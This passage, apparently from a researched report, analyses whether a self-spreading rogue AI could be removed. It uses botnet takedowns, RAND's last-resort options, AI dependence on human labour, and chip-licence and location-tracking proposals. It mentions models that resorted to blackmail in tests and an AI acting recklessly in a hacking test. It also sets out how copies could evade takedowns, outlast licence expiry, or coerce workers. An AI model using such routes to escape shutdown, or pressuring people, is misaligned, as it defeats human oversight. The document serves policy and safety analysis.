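| 1 day | 50% | About 1,000 times |
| 3 days | 21% | 10 times |
| 7 days | 9% | 2.7 times |
| 30 days | 2.3% | 1.3 times |

Small differences in the removal rate matter a lot near the threshold. If copies would otherwise double every three days and defenders remove 20% a day, the total still doubles about every 88 days. At 25% a day, the total halves every 12 days. At 30%, it halves every five or six days, and getting from two million copies to one takes almost four months.

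The percentage of copies that must be removed each day stays the same however many there are, but the work grows with the number of copies. Removing 21% of 1,000 copies means finding 210 a day, while removing 21% of two million means finding more than 400,000 a day. This is one reason to take seriously the warning from Somani and colleagues that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

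The formula assumes that the AI never runs out of easy targets, which is too pessimistic. It also assumes that all copies are equally easy to find, which is too optimistic, since defenders will probably find the careless ones first. Finally, it assumes that cleaned machines stay clean. If a quarter of them are soon reinfected, defenders have to clean about 28% a day instead of 21%.

Defenders can also slow the growth. If a security update closes the hole the AI uses most and the doubling time rises from three days to seven, removing 9% a day is enough.

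### What it took to stop two botnets

Nobody has had to remove a self-spreading AI from the world's computers, but police and security companies have a lot of practice with botnets. Kimwolf, the network of hijacked TV boxes, is a good test case because it ran on the kind of hardware that Zhou and Freeman had in mind.

Kimwolf grew out of an older botnet in October 2025. By early January, according to Krebs on Security (2026), it had more than two million devices, two-thirds of them TV boxes with no built-in security. On 2 January the security firm Synthient published the weakness that let Kimwolf spread so quickly. Publication slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but Krebs on Security reports that several other botnets then copied its method and competed for the same devices.

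A less established source, Hive Security (2026), says that Kimwolf lost 600,000 devices and returned to two million within days. If so, a single removal of about 30% of the network made no lasting difference, which is what the formula predicts when removal stops and the devices remain vulnerable.

The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes a joint operation on 19 March by the United States, Canada and Germany against Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had hijacked more than three million devices. American investigators seized internet domains and virtual servers, while Canadian and German authorities targeted the people who ran the botnets.

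Seizing servers works because hijacked devices depend on them for orders. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* explains that every device has to contact a command server, whose address is normally a web domain name written into the malicious software. Investigators who take that name from the company that registered it can disrupt the whole botnet without finding any of the hijacked TV boxes.

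But the boxes stay infected after a disruption, and the criminals learn from it. Kimwolf was disrupted twice in December, and in February Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a new version. This version gets its command address from a blockchain, a ledger with copies on thousands of computers, so there is no company that a court can order to hand over the address. It was still running months after the March operation. Police arrested an alleged operator in Canada in May, but it is unclear whether the same people are behind the new version.

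Sality, a botnet that began in 2003, had no central server. Infected computers passed orders to one another, and each kept a list of well-connected machines, called super peers, to contact. Kapko (2026) reports in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* that Sality infected more than 11 million devices over its lifetime and that police work against it dated back to 2017.

The security company CrowdStrike disrupted Sality on 31 August 2026 by putting false entries into the lists. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) describes how the infected computers lost contact with one another and then with the operator. A CrowdStrike researcher called it the most complex takedown the company had done. The takedown cut off more than 15,000 computers, which remained infected but could no longer receive commands, and the operator is still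 free.

Kimwolf lasted about five months before the big police operation, and Sality lasted 23 years. Much of the difference probably comes from Sality's design, but some may come from police priorities. Kimwolf took part in record-breaking attacks, including on US military networks. CrowdStrike estimates that Sality's operator stole at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency through the main method it used over the past eight years, which is not much for a botnet of that age.

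Sality also shows that a network without a centre can be beaten, as does Glassworm. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes how the company and its partners disrupted this botnet even though it had four separate command channels, including a blockchain and a peer-to-peer network.

A replacement device can already be infected when it is sold. In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that Google took legal action against the domains and servers that controlled them. Google concluded that the manufacturer had installed the malware before selling the boxes, so an owner who replaced an infected box with a new one of the same make might have ended up with the same malware.

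### Copies that don't need orders

All these takedowns worked by cutting the hijacked machines off from whoever was giving the orders, which left the machines harmless or nearly so. But a copy of an AI that carries its own model can work out what to do next by itself. Cutting the copies off from each other would stop them from coordinating but leave each one running. Defenders would then have to find the machines one by one, and would be back to removing 21% a day.

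The AI worms that researchers have built so far depend on machines that police could seize or disconnect like any command server. Zhou and Freeman's worm and the one from Toronto both needed more powerful machines to run the model that directed them. An internet provider could also stop a model split across TV boxes in different homes by blocking the traffic between them. A gaming PC that holds a whole model can run it without relying on other machines.

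Its size would also make the AI easier to notice. The Kimwolf program that Unit 42 analysed is less than 2 MB. A compressed 27-billion-parameter model is about 13.5 GB, thousands of times as big, and running it keeps a graphics card busy and hot. Owners would be more likely to notice that than a few stray web requests. Internet providers could look for homes that keep sending each other files of that size, although people download bigger games every day.

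The AI's main advantage would be its ability to change its methods. CrowdStrike had time to take Sality's software apart and work out how to turn its lists of super peers against it. If a thousand copies of an AI each rewrote their own code, as the Toronto worm did, and each found a different way to stay in touch, no single method would disconnect them all.

### RAND's three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three measures that would affect machines everywhere at once and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. He assumes that an AI has spread around the world, or is likely to, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He leaves out cutting power to data centres because it is a local measure, and military strikes on computing or power infrastructure because they would be hard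 to carry out globally.

**Another AI.** A "hunter/killer" AI would break into the machines that the rogue AI had taken over and delete it. "Digital vermin" would be software that copies itself onto the same machines and uses up their processing power, leaving less for the rogue. Hunters could help in the removal race because they could multiply as fast as their targets, whereas human security teams can't double every three days.

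The hunter could also use whole data centres openly, while the rogue would have to gather stolen computers. But Vermeer suspects that a hunter under tight human control might be unable to beat an uncontrolled rogue, and that a hunter without such control could itself become a threat. A built-in off switch would help people remove the software later, but the rogue might find the switch and use it first. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. They would probably also do the least damage to infrastructure, although the vermin would slow down everything else running on the machines they occupied.

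**Shutting down the internet.** This would stop the AI from spreading further and keep its copies from coordinating. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it:

- *Routing.* Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew these announcements together, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need control of nearly all of those networks, and most are probably based abroad.
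- *Names.* Thirteen root servers sit at the top of the system that turns names of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most lookups would fail about a day after a shutdown. An AI could avoid the problem by using the numerical addresses directly.
- *Cables.* Networks meet at more than 1,500 exchange points, and there are over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would carry on.

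Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful amount of time. A partial one would still slow the AI down, especially if its model is large. Over a surviving link of 100 megabits per second, a terabyte of weights takes about 22 hours to transfer, while a 13.5 GB model takes 18 minutes. Short instructions to other copies would get through almost any link.

Shutting down the internet would do people enormous harm, because banks, emergency services, armies and the control systems of power and water companies depend on it. The shutdown also wouldn't delete any copies of the AI. People would have to delete them afterwards, on machines all over the world, without the internet to help them organise the work.

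A nuclear warhead detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics below. At its strongest, the pulse puts about 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which may be enough to destroy the small components connected to it. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A metal-sided building without windows cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and large computing facilities tend to be in solid buildings.

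Each nuclear detonation would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or about 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 detonations. To other nuclear powers, this would look like the start of a nuclear war, and they might respond as if it were one. The pulses would probably also damage power grids, so people could lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI, while the AI survived in shielded buildings or restored itself from backups. Vermeer says this option may not be viable, and that cutting the power to a data centre or a region would probably be better where officials know which machines to stop.

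Vermeer suggests using hunter AIs first, then an internet shutdown to contain whatever is left, and the pulse only if everything else fails. Still, the study concludes that the existing tools are unlikely to be reliable. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer said that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work.

Considering only options that one country can carry out alone may make the prospects look worse than they are. Vermeer points out that with plans and agreements already in place, many countries could act locally at the same time, which would do less damage and be more likely to succeed. The Sality operation did this on a small scale, when authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania seized domains while CrowdStrike attacked the network. Governments have barely started to practise for anything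 bigger. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on one of the few attempts, an exercise run four times in which players had to advise the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

### When the weights are public

If the AI is an open-weight model, cleaning every infected machine might not stop it permanently, because somebody could download the model again the next day and restart the spread.

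*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, and shares its view that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The paper sorts the developments that could stop governments from restraining AI by how easily they could be reversed. It classes the spread of chips into many hands as difficult to reverse. It classes releasing the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, along with training such a model, even if the developer never releases it.

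Training is on the list because nobody knows how to prove that a model is gone. During training, developers routinely keep many copies of a model on different chips and save snapshots. Someone could have copied any of these, and the developer could keep one more easily than any outsider. If a government deleted every copy of a dangerous model and invited a rival to check, the rival could inspect the whole data centre and still be unable to rule out a copy on a portable drive elsewhere. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

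Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to stop the training of such models, because controlling their use afterwards is much harder. A few GPUs can run a model that took tens of thousands to train, so a government would have to monitor even small clusters.

Even control of training may not last. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 100,000 GPUs to train today would take only 100 in 1.7 to 6.3 years. That range is wide, but governments often take well over 6.3 years to negotiate and ratify a treaty.

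The argument depends a lot on what counts as "catastrophically dangerous". Barnett includes models that could help develop a more harmful successor, and models that someone could modify to do so. That definition may cover a lot of useful software. Barnett replies that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments should act early. A critic could answer that this reasoning would justify restrictions at almost any time.

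Open-weight models also help the people who have to deal with the consequences, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its break-in. Nobody can recall a released model, but it may become less dangerous over time, because defenders will fix many of the flaws it can exploit and will have newer models of their own. This works for computer security, where flaws can be patched, but it would work much less well against a model that helped people make a biological weapon.

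### Machines in someone else's country

An AI that is easy to find can still be hard to stop if it runs abroad. The American shutdown powers that exist or that Congress has considered work through American companies and courts. The servers behind the new version of Kimwolf appear to be in St Petersburg, and CrowdStrike believes that Sality's operator works from Bashkortostan, also in Russia. The Sality takedown succeeded without Russian help because CrowdStrike could disconnect the victims' computers without acting against the operator. Disconnecting them wouldn't stop an AI that ran on servers in Russia if the Russian government wanted to keep it running.

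In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed that countries restrain one another in a way that borrows from nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would threaten to disable the project through cyberattacks or, if necessary, attacks on its data centres. Each state would know its own project was vulnerable, so none would race too far ahead.

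The largest AI projects are plausible targets for such a threat. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance. These sites can't be moved, and they stop working if they lose power or cooling. Damaging one could delay the training of a new model for months.

It is much harder to stop a finished model by destroying chips than to stop one still in training, because the weights may be on a drive in another city. The government that owns the model could then restart it on surviving accelerators, and 13 would be enough even for a model with a trillion parameters. States may also keep AI chips in secret military data centres, which rivals would have to find before they could threaten to attack them.

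Deterrence also requires leaders to believe that a rival would attack. Barnett worries that governments might be unwilling to commit to using force, but expects that leaders frightened enough to hold back their own AI would probably use force against someone else's. They might also be frightened enough to attack by mistake, because a government can't easily tell from outside whether a rival's data centre is training a dangerous model or serving a popular chatbot. Bombing the data centre of a nuclear-armed state could start a war that does much more harm than the model would have.

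Countries would avoid some of these problems if they agreed to let each other's inspectors in. Barnett points to the treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But inspectors can count missiles more easily than copies of a file, so such an agreement would work better for keeping a dangerous model from being built than for getting rid of one that already exists.

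### Could people live with it?

Removing every copy may be the wrong goal. People have put up with computer viruses for decades, and no government has switched off the internet to get rid of one such virus, Sality. Barnett accepts that some AI systems able to copy themselves and survive might spread widely but be far from capable of large-scale harm. If a weak AI ran on a few hundred thousand TV boxes and mostly sent scam messages, it would be a nuisance, and the sensible response would be to treat it like other malware.

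A small change to the removal formula shows what living with it might involve. Suppose there are 10 million vulnerable machines, cleaned machines become vulnerable again, and the AI spreads more slowly as uninfected targets become scarcer. With an initial doubling time of three days, the number of infected machines settles at the level where daily growth and daily removal cancel out:

share infected = 1 − d × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − r)).

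If defenders clean 10% of infected machines a day, about 54% of the vulnerable machines stay infected, or 5.4 million. If they clean 20% a day, about 3.4% stay infected, or 340,000. So defenders who fall just short of the 21% they need to wipe out the AI can still limit it to a small share of machines. They would have to keep cleaning indefinitely, though, and real networks are much messier than this calculation assumes.

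The comparison with malware is weakest on how the software changes after it has spread. Sality's operator could send out new programs, but somebody had to write them, and for about eight years the main one did little more than redirect cryptocurrency payments. An AI that kept downloading better open-weight models might become much more capable on the same 340,000 machines without infecting any more, so defenders who counted infected machines would see no change.

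## How long could AI run without people to supply power, repairs and chips?

An AI that had spread too widely for anyone to remove would still need electricity, working machines and, eventually, new machines. People run the power stations, replace broken parts and make the chips. This suggests a long-run form of the hardware argument, in which an AI that nobody can switch off still can't get rid of people, because it would eventually lose the power and hardware it needs to run.

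AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* applies this to the most extreme case, in which a transformative AI (TAI) kills everyone. If everyone died tomorrow, the machines would stop soon afterwards, so the AI would also be destroying itself. Vermeer's team at RAND reached a similar view when it looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to succeed, including the ability to keep running without human support.

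How long the machines would last depends on what fails first.

### Power

*When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a Straight Dope column from the early 2000s, considers how long power plants would run without people. Drawing on many months in power station control rooms, its writer, Una, estimated that many coal plants would shut down within 12 to 18 hours, because they need someone to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours and someone on a bulldozer to push coal onto a conveyor. Gas pipelines would keep their pressure for one to three days. Nuclear plants might run for a few days to a week, and hydroelectric plants for days or weeks.

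The grid would fail before its most reliable plants did, because each plant that shuts down disrupts the others. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours. Coal supplied about half of American electricity at the time of that guess and supplies much less now, so the details are out of date. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also says that fossil-fuel plants would run for 24 hours or less without a continuous fuel supply.

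An AI that could work the controls would keep the power on longer. Una thought that operators with enough warning could cut off parts of the grid to save fuel. Coal plants had enough coal on site for 45 to 60 days, and nuclear plants could run for a year or more before refuelling. But someone would still have to move the coal, and refuelling a reactor takes many specialists.

Data centres' backup generators can run for up to 96 hours on fuel stored on site, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*. That figure assumes the whole site stays on, but an AI trying to survive could shut most of it down. An Amazon data centre in Manassas, Virginia, has 93 generators of 2.5 megawatts each. If each had 96 hours of fuel and the AI ran them one at a time, they could power more than 1,000 accelerators for 372 days. The wiring might not allow this, and some generators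 would break down. National Geographic gives backup generators a 40% failure rate, which would cut the total to about 223 days.

A few accelerators could run for longer than the main grid on solar panels and batteries. National Geographic suggests that a small automated grid of this kind could keep going for days, weeks or possibly years. Several kilowatts would be enough to run one copy of a trillion-parameter model. So losing the people who run the main grid would end AI on anything like its present scale within days, but a few copies might keep running for much longer.

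Data centres with their own power plants still depend on people for fuel and repairs. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that rely mainly on such plants, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. In July 2026 a small off-grid site in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel. Malik (2026) reports in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* that rapid swings in power demand from AI work make batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out early.

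### Chips without spare parts

A log Meta published in 2024 gives an idea of how quickly accelerators would fail if the power stayed on but nobody replaced anything. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the accelerators or their memory caused 220 interruptions. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* uses these figures to estimate a failure rate of about 9% a year.

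Newer data suggest a similar rate. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that a cluster of that size has a failure every 18 minutes, or about 29,000 a year. In Meta's log from a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs, faulty GPUs and their memory caused about 31% of interruptions. Other causes included software bugs, network cables and crashes that a reboot fixed. If the same share holds for the larger cluster, it has about 9,000 GPU faults a year, again equal to 9% of its GPUs. The share of chips destroyed may be lower, because a memory error can interrupt training without destroying the chip.

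Other evidence on how long GPUs last varies widely. Tom's Hardware also reports an unnamed Google engineer's estimate that data centre GPUs last only one to three years. The software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts this. He points out that the head of Amazon Web Services said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia made from 2020 to 2024. Goedecke also found an anonymous comment saying that a university cluster had lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or under 4% a year.

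If a fraction f of the working chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is (1 − f)ᵗ. The 30% row below roughly matches the Google engineer's estimate, since at that rate about half the chips fail within two years.

| Annual failure rate | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96% | 88% | 82% |
| 9% | 91% | 75% | 62% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 17% |

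If 9% of the working accelerators in a cluster failed each year and were not replaced, a cluster that started with 100,000 would have about 62,000 left after five years. Their memory could hold about 4,800 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

Counting surviving chips one by one is optimistic, because accelerators work in linked groups, often eight to a server. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) points out that one dead GPU makes its whole group less useful. If 9% of chips failed each year and the AI could use only servers with all eight chips working, 47% of its servers would be usable after one year (0.91⁸), 10% after three and 2% after five. Software that used the healthy chips in damaged servers could avoid much of this loss, and a model small enough to run on one chip wouldn't have the problem.

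The calculation also assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones, and that the cooling and network switches keep working. Neither is likely over five years. A single failed pump could overheat hundreds of functioning chips. But the AI could leave most of its chips switched off as spares, which would probably slow their wear.

So chips would fail much more slowly than the grid, and an AI that had secured its power might not need new ones for years. Getting them would be very hard. TSMC alone makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, according to Klingler-Vidra's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (2026). It has some competition, since TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought out chips of the newest generation before TSMC did. An AI that only had to survive could also make do with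 older designs. But every chip factory needs machines, chemicals and spare parts from many other companies, and those companies need people too.

### An AI population that needs nobody

In January 2026, Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, described what it would take to end this dependence. A "self-sufficient AI population" is a set of AI systems and supporting chips, power plants, factories and robots that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. It would have to repair and replace everything it ran on. It could grow at first by making its software more efficient and fitting more copies on the same chips, but eventually it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and build new chip factories.

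An AI could not meet this definition through intelligence alone. If people still did all the repairs, an AI that knew how to fix a power line would have no robots to send once the people were gone.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee estimate when a population of AI systems could supply its own power, repairs and chips. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening, with 50 years as his middle estimate. They disagree mainly about robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots aren't very useful yet because the AI controlling them is too weak, and AI is improving quickly. Lee thinks that their bodies are also a problem. Human hands have a fine sense of touch, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot whose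 elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying. He also points to delivery robots he saw six years ago, which seemed about to become common on pavements but still haven't.

How soon AI could run without people also depends on how many robots it would need. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, and none of the robots broke, they would have made 5 million after nine years but would need more than 13 years to make 100 million. Cotra's forecast is easier to believe if a few million robots are enough, which Lee doubts. He gives the example of a mine in Chile that needs someone on site to do the 1% of the work that its machines can't.

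Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that an intelligent enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for work that companies badly want to automate than for the work of the thousands of obscure suppliers that chip factories also depend on.

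### What robots do now

Robots in working data centres mostly inspect equipment and monitor conditions. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* lists inspection rounds, leak detection, and temperature and airflow mapping among the most promising near-term uses. These help technicians find faults, but technicians still have to make the repairs.

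Repair is harder, partly because of cables. In experiments, a robot built by Microsoft researchers has used one arm to move cables out of the way and the other to plug a network part into the cleared port. The Japanese company SoftBank has tried to adapt the building to the robot instead. Its *Inside Look* (2025) describes a server rack without cables, which lets a robot install or replace a server by pushing it into place. If companies adopt racks like this widely, robots could replace failed servers long before they have anything like human hands.

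Robots have also begun to help with construction and recycling. RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026) reports that one large cloud company used a drilling robot in ten phases of data centre building, and that Amazon's machines process used hardware and extend its life by one to two years. The extra years would matter a lot to an AI without new chips. Christa's *Humanoid Robots are Set to Assemble Nvidia's GB300 Servers in the USA* reports that Foxconn, which assembles servers for Nvidia, planned to have humanoid robots working in its Houston factory by early 2026.

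Chip factories are probably more automated. Lee assumes that machines already do most of the routine work there and that people are needed mainly when a machine breaks. Cotra would like someone to measure this for TSMC and every other step of the supply chain. She guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees.

### Does dependence give people control?

An AI that depended on people might be in a similar position to kings, who relied on farmers for food but didn't take orders from them. The farmers could have starved the king if they had all withheld their grain, but any farmer who did it alone would have been punished, and most had families to feed. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and stay in charge while people still did key physical tasks for them.

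An AI might get people to maintain its hardware without threatening them. A technician who is paid as usual has no reason to ask who wrote a work order to replace a cooling pump. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* observes that people already work long hours to build server farms and expand power supplies for AI. If persuasion and pay failed, the AI could try blackmail, as several models did in Anthropic's tests.

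Workers' bargaining power depends on how many of them the AI needs. Suppose 10,000 people in a region can repair cooling systems and the AI needs 50 of them. A strike works only if at least 9,951 refuse. The engineers who keep an advanced chip factory running are much harder to replace, so a few hundred of them might stop production. But the AI would still have its existing chips, and at a 9% failure rate it could wait out a strike for years. Power workers could disrupt the AI within hours, but they would also cut off power to hospitals and homes, including their own.

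This dependence should shrink as robots improve. Cotra and Lee discuss a halfway stage in which people without special skills, equipped with cameras and earpieces, do whatever an AI tells them. Cotra thinks a few thousand of these people, alongside millions of robots, might eventually be enough. Lee thinks it would take far more and hopes that people wouldn't put up with it. The number matters because an AI might manage to coerce or recruit a few thousand people, but tens of millions would be much harder.

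AI Impacts makes a good case that AI's dependence on people at least delays any loss of human control. To do without people safely, an AI would have to persuade or coerce skilled workers all over the world, or learn their jobs and test that it could do them. People would probably notice an AI that was making chips and running its own power grid, even if they could not tell whether it was lying about its goals.

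However, people may themselves build the automated infrastructure that AI would need to run without them. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their work as fast as they can because it is cheaper, so a chip factory run by AI would look like good business rather than a warning. An AI that was already secure could also wait, since people who had lost control would probably not regain it, as Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues.

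Dependence on people also restrains an AI only if it plans ahead and cares about the result. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without long-term goals might not mind destroying itself, although it would also have less reason to seize power. An AI as reckless as Claude Mythos 5 was in its hacking test could wreck a power grid without considering that it needed the electricity.

An AI that does plan ahead would value people's labour, and people could use this to insist on inspections or limits while the AI still needs them. They may not know when that need ends, and might find out only by going on strike. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people do a few scattered tasks, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are.

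## Can chips, clouds and power supplies be made a more reliable check?

As long as AI depends on people for its chips and electricity, governments and companies can attach conditions to supplying them, an approach called compute governance. Its supporters want to set up checks on chips, cloud services and power connections before an emergency, so that stopping a dangerous AI depends less on one person noticing it and daring to shut it down.

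A 2024 paper by Girish Sastry and co-authors from universities and AI companies made the case for using computing hardware as a check on AI. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* quotes its claim that compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Large data centres are hard to hide because they need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. A seller can refuse to supply someone with chips, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and look up how fast each one is.

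The other part of the argument is that very few companies design or make advanced AI chips. Barnett thinks this makes new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold.

These checks all apply better to training a leading model than to running one, because running one takes far fewer chips. The table shows which premise of the hardware argument each proposed check would mainly support.

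| Check | Premise it would support | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip licence that expires | 5 (willing and allowed), 6 (in time), 7 (no other copy) | Proposal |
| Keep-alive signal | The same, but mainly 6 | Proposal |
| Location check | 4 (knowing when) | In use on some chips; Congress close to requiring checks on exports |
| Register of large clusters | 4, 6 | Optional record of exported chips in the same bill |
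| Identity checks on cloud customers | 4, 7 | US rule in force, aimed mainly at Chinese companies |
| Protection of weights | 7 | Mostly up to developers |
| Conditions on power connections | 4, 5, 6 | In force in some places, for energy reasons |

### Chips that stop by default

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. HotHardware describes a similar idea from Sastry's paper, in which an extra processor on the accelerator holds a certificate that a regulator must renew periodically.

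To issue such a licence, the regulator could send the chip a short message containing the chip's identity number and an expiry date, signed with a secret key. The extra processor can check the signature but can't forge one. If the date passes and no new message has arrived, the processor stops the accelerator or slows it down. The processor also needs a clock that the owner can't turn back.

Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a much stricter version to Hall, in which every data centre chip would stop operating unless it received a message from the authorities every minute.

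Unlike an ordinary off switch, which somebody has to use, an expiring licence stops an AI unless somebody renews it. This helps with premise 5 because the owner doesn't have to be willing to stop the AI. Officials don't have to find the chip either. If smugglers have hidden a server in a warehouse and can't renew its licence, it will stop by itself.

A hijacked server is harder to stop, because its unsuspecting owner keeps renewing the licence. The regulator would have to know which chips to refuse, so premise 4 would still be a problem. It could refuse all renewals, but that would stop every licensed chip in the world, including those hospitals use.

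The length of the licence matters a lot. Suppose licences last 30 days, and an AI takes over some servers just after their owners have renewed. Even if officials identify the servers the same day and refuse the next renewal, the AI can keep running on them for almost 30 days. If its copies double every three days, as in the earlier examples, and it doesn't run out of machines, they could double about ten times before the licences expire, which is roughly a thousandfold increase.

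If a chip needed a signal from a regulator every minute to keep running, the AI would have to stop within a minute of the regulator refusing to send one. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, it could send only 75 GB of a terabyte of weights in that time. But the signal would be missing whether the regulator refused to send it or the network failed to deliver it, so every network fault longer than a minute would stop the chip too. A connection that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year.

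The regulator's own computers could fail as well. The table shows what would happen if they went down for 15 hours, as Amazon's cloud service did in October 2025.

| How long each message is valid | Longest run after a refusal | Possible growth in that time | Effect of a 15-hour failure at the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | Almost none | Every licensed chip stops |
| 1 day, renewed hourly | 1 day | 26% | No chip stops |
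| 30 days, renewed daily | 30 days | About 1,000 times | No chip stops |

A day looks like a reasonable compromise, although an AI can copy its weights elsewhere in much less than a day. The regulator could also send an immediate stop order and rely on the expiry date only if the chip didn't respond. An AI that controlled the server might block the order, but it would then have at most a day left on that server.

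Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but that CNAS thinks engineers would need to harden them against sophisticated attempts to get around them. Countries with access to these chips would also have to coordinate so that all the most advanced chips had the mechanism.

Bill Foster, a Democratic US congressman who used to design chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from booting up. Congress has since been considering the Chip Security Act, which focuses on tracking.

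### Knowing where the chips are

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message from a server at a known location. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* explains that the server measures how long the data takes to travel. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer unless someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another machine.

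This method is accurate enough to identify a country, but often not a building. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that it is accurate to within about 20 miles at best.

Nvidia already offers a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date. Nvidia also visits customers' sites to check that products are still where they should be. The tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, which is under 1% of the number Guan and colleagues estimate Nvidia shipped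 in four years.

The Chip Security Act would legally require checks on exported chips. In June its House sponsor offered a version for the annual defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a way of verifying that exported AI chips had not gone somewhere they are not allowed. It could choose among inspections, signed statements from trusted companies and location signals. By 9 December the act was in the House's final version of the defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass that bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

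Chip companies have publicly disputed whether this is feasible, though perhaps less so in private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also complains that trade associations want the technology proven worldwide before anyone may require it, which would make such proof hard to get.

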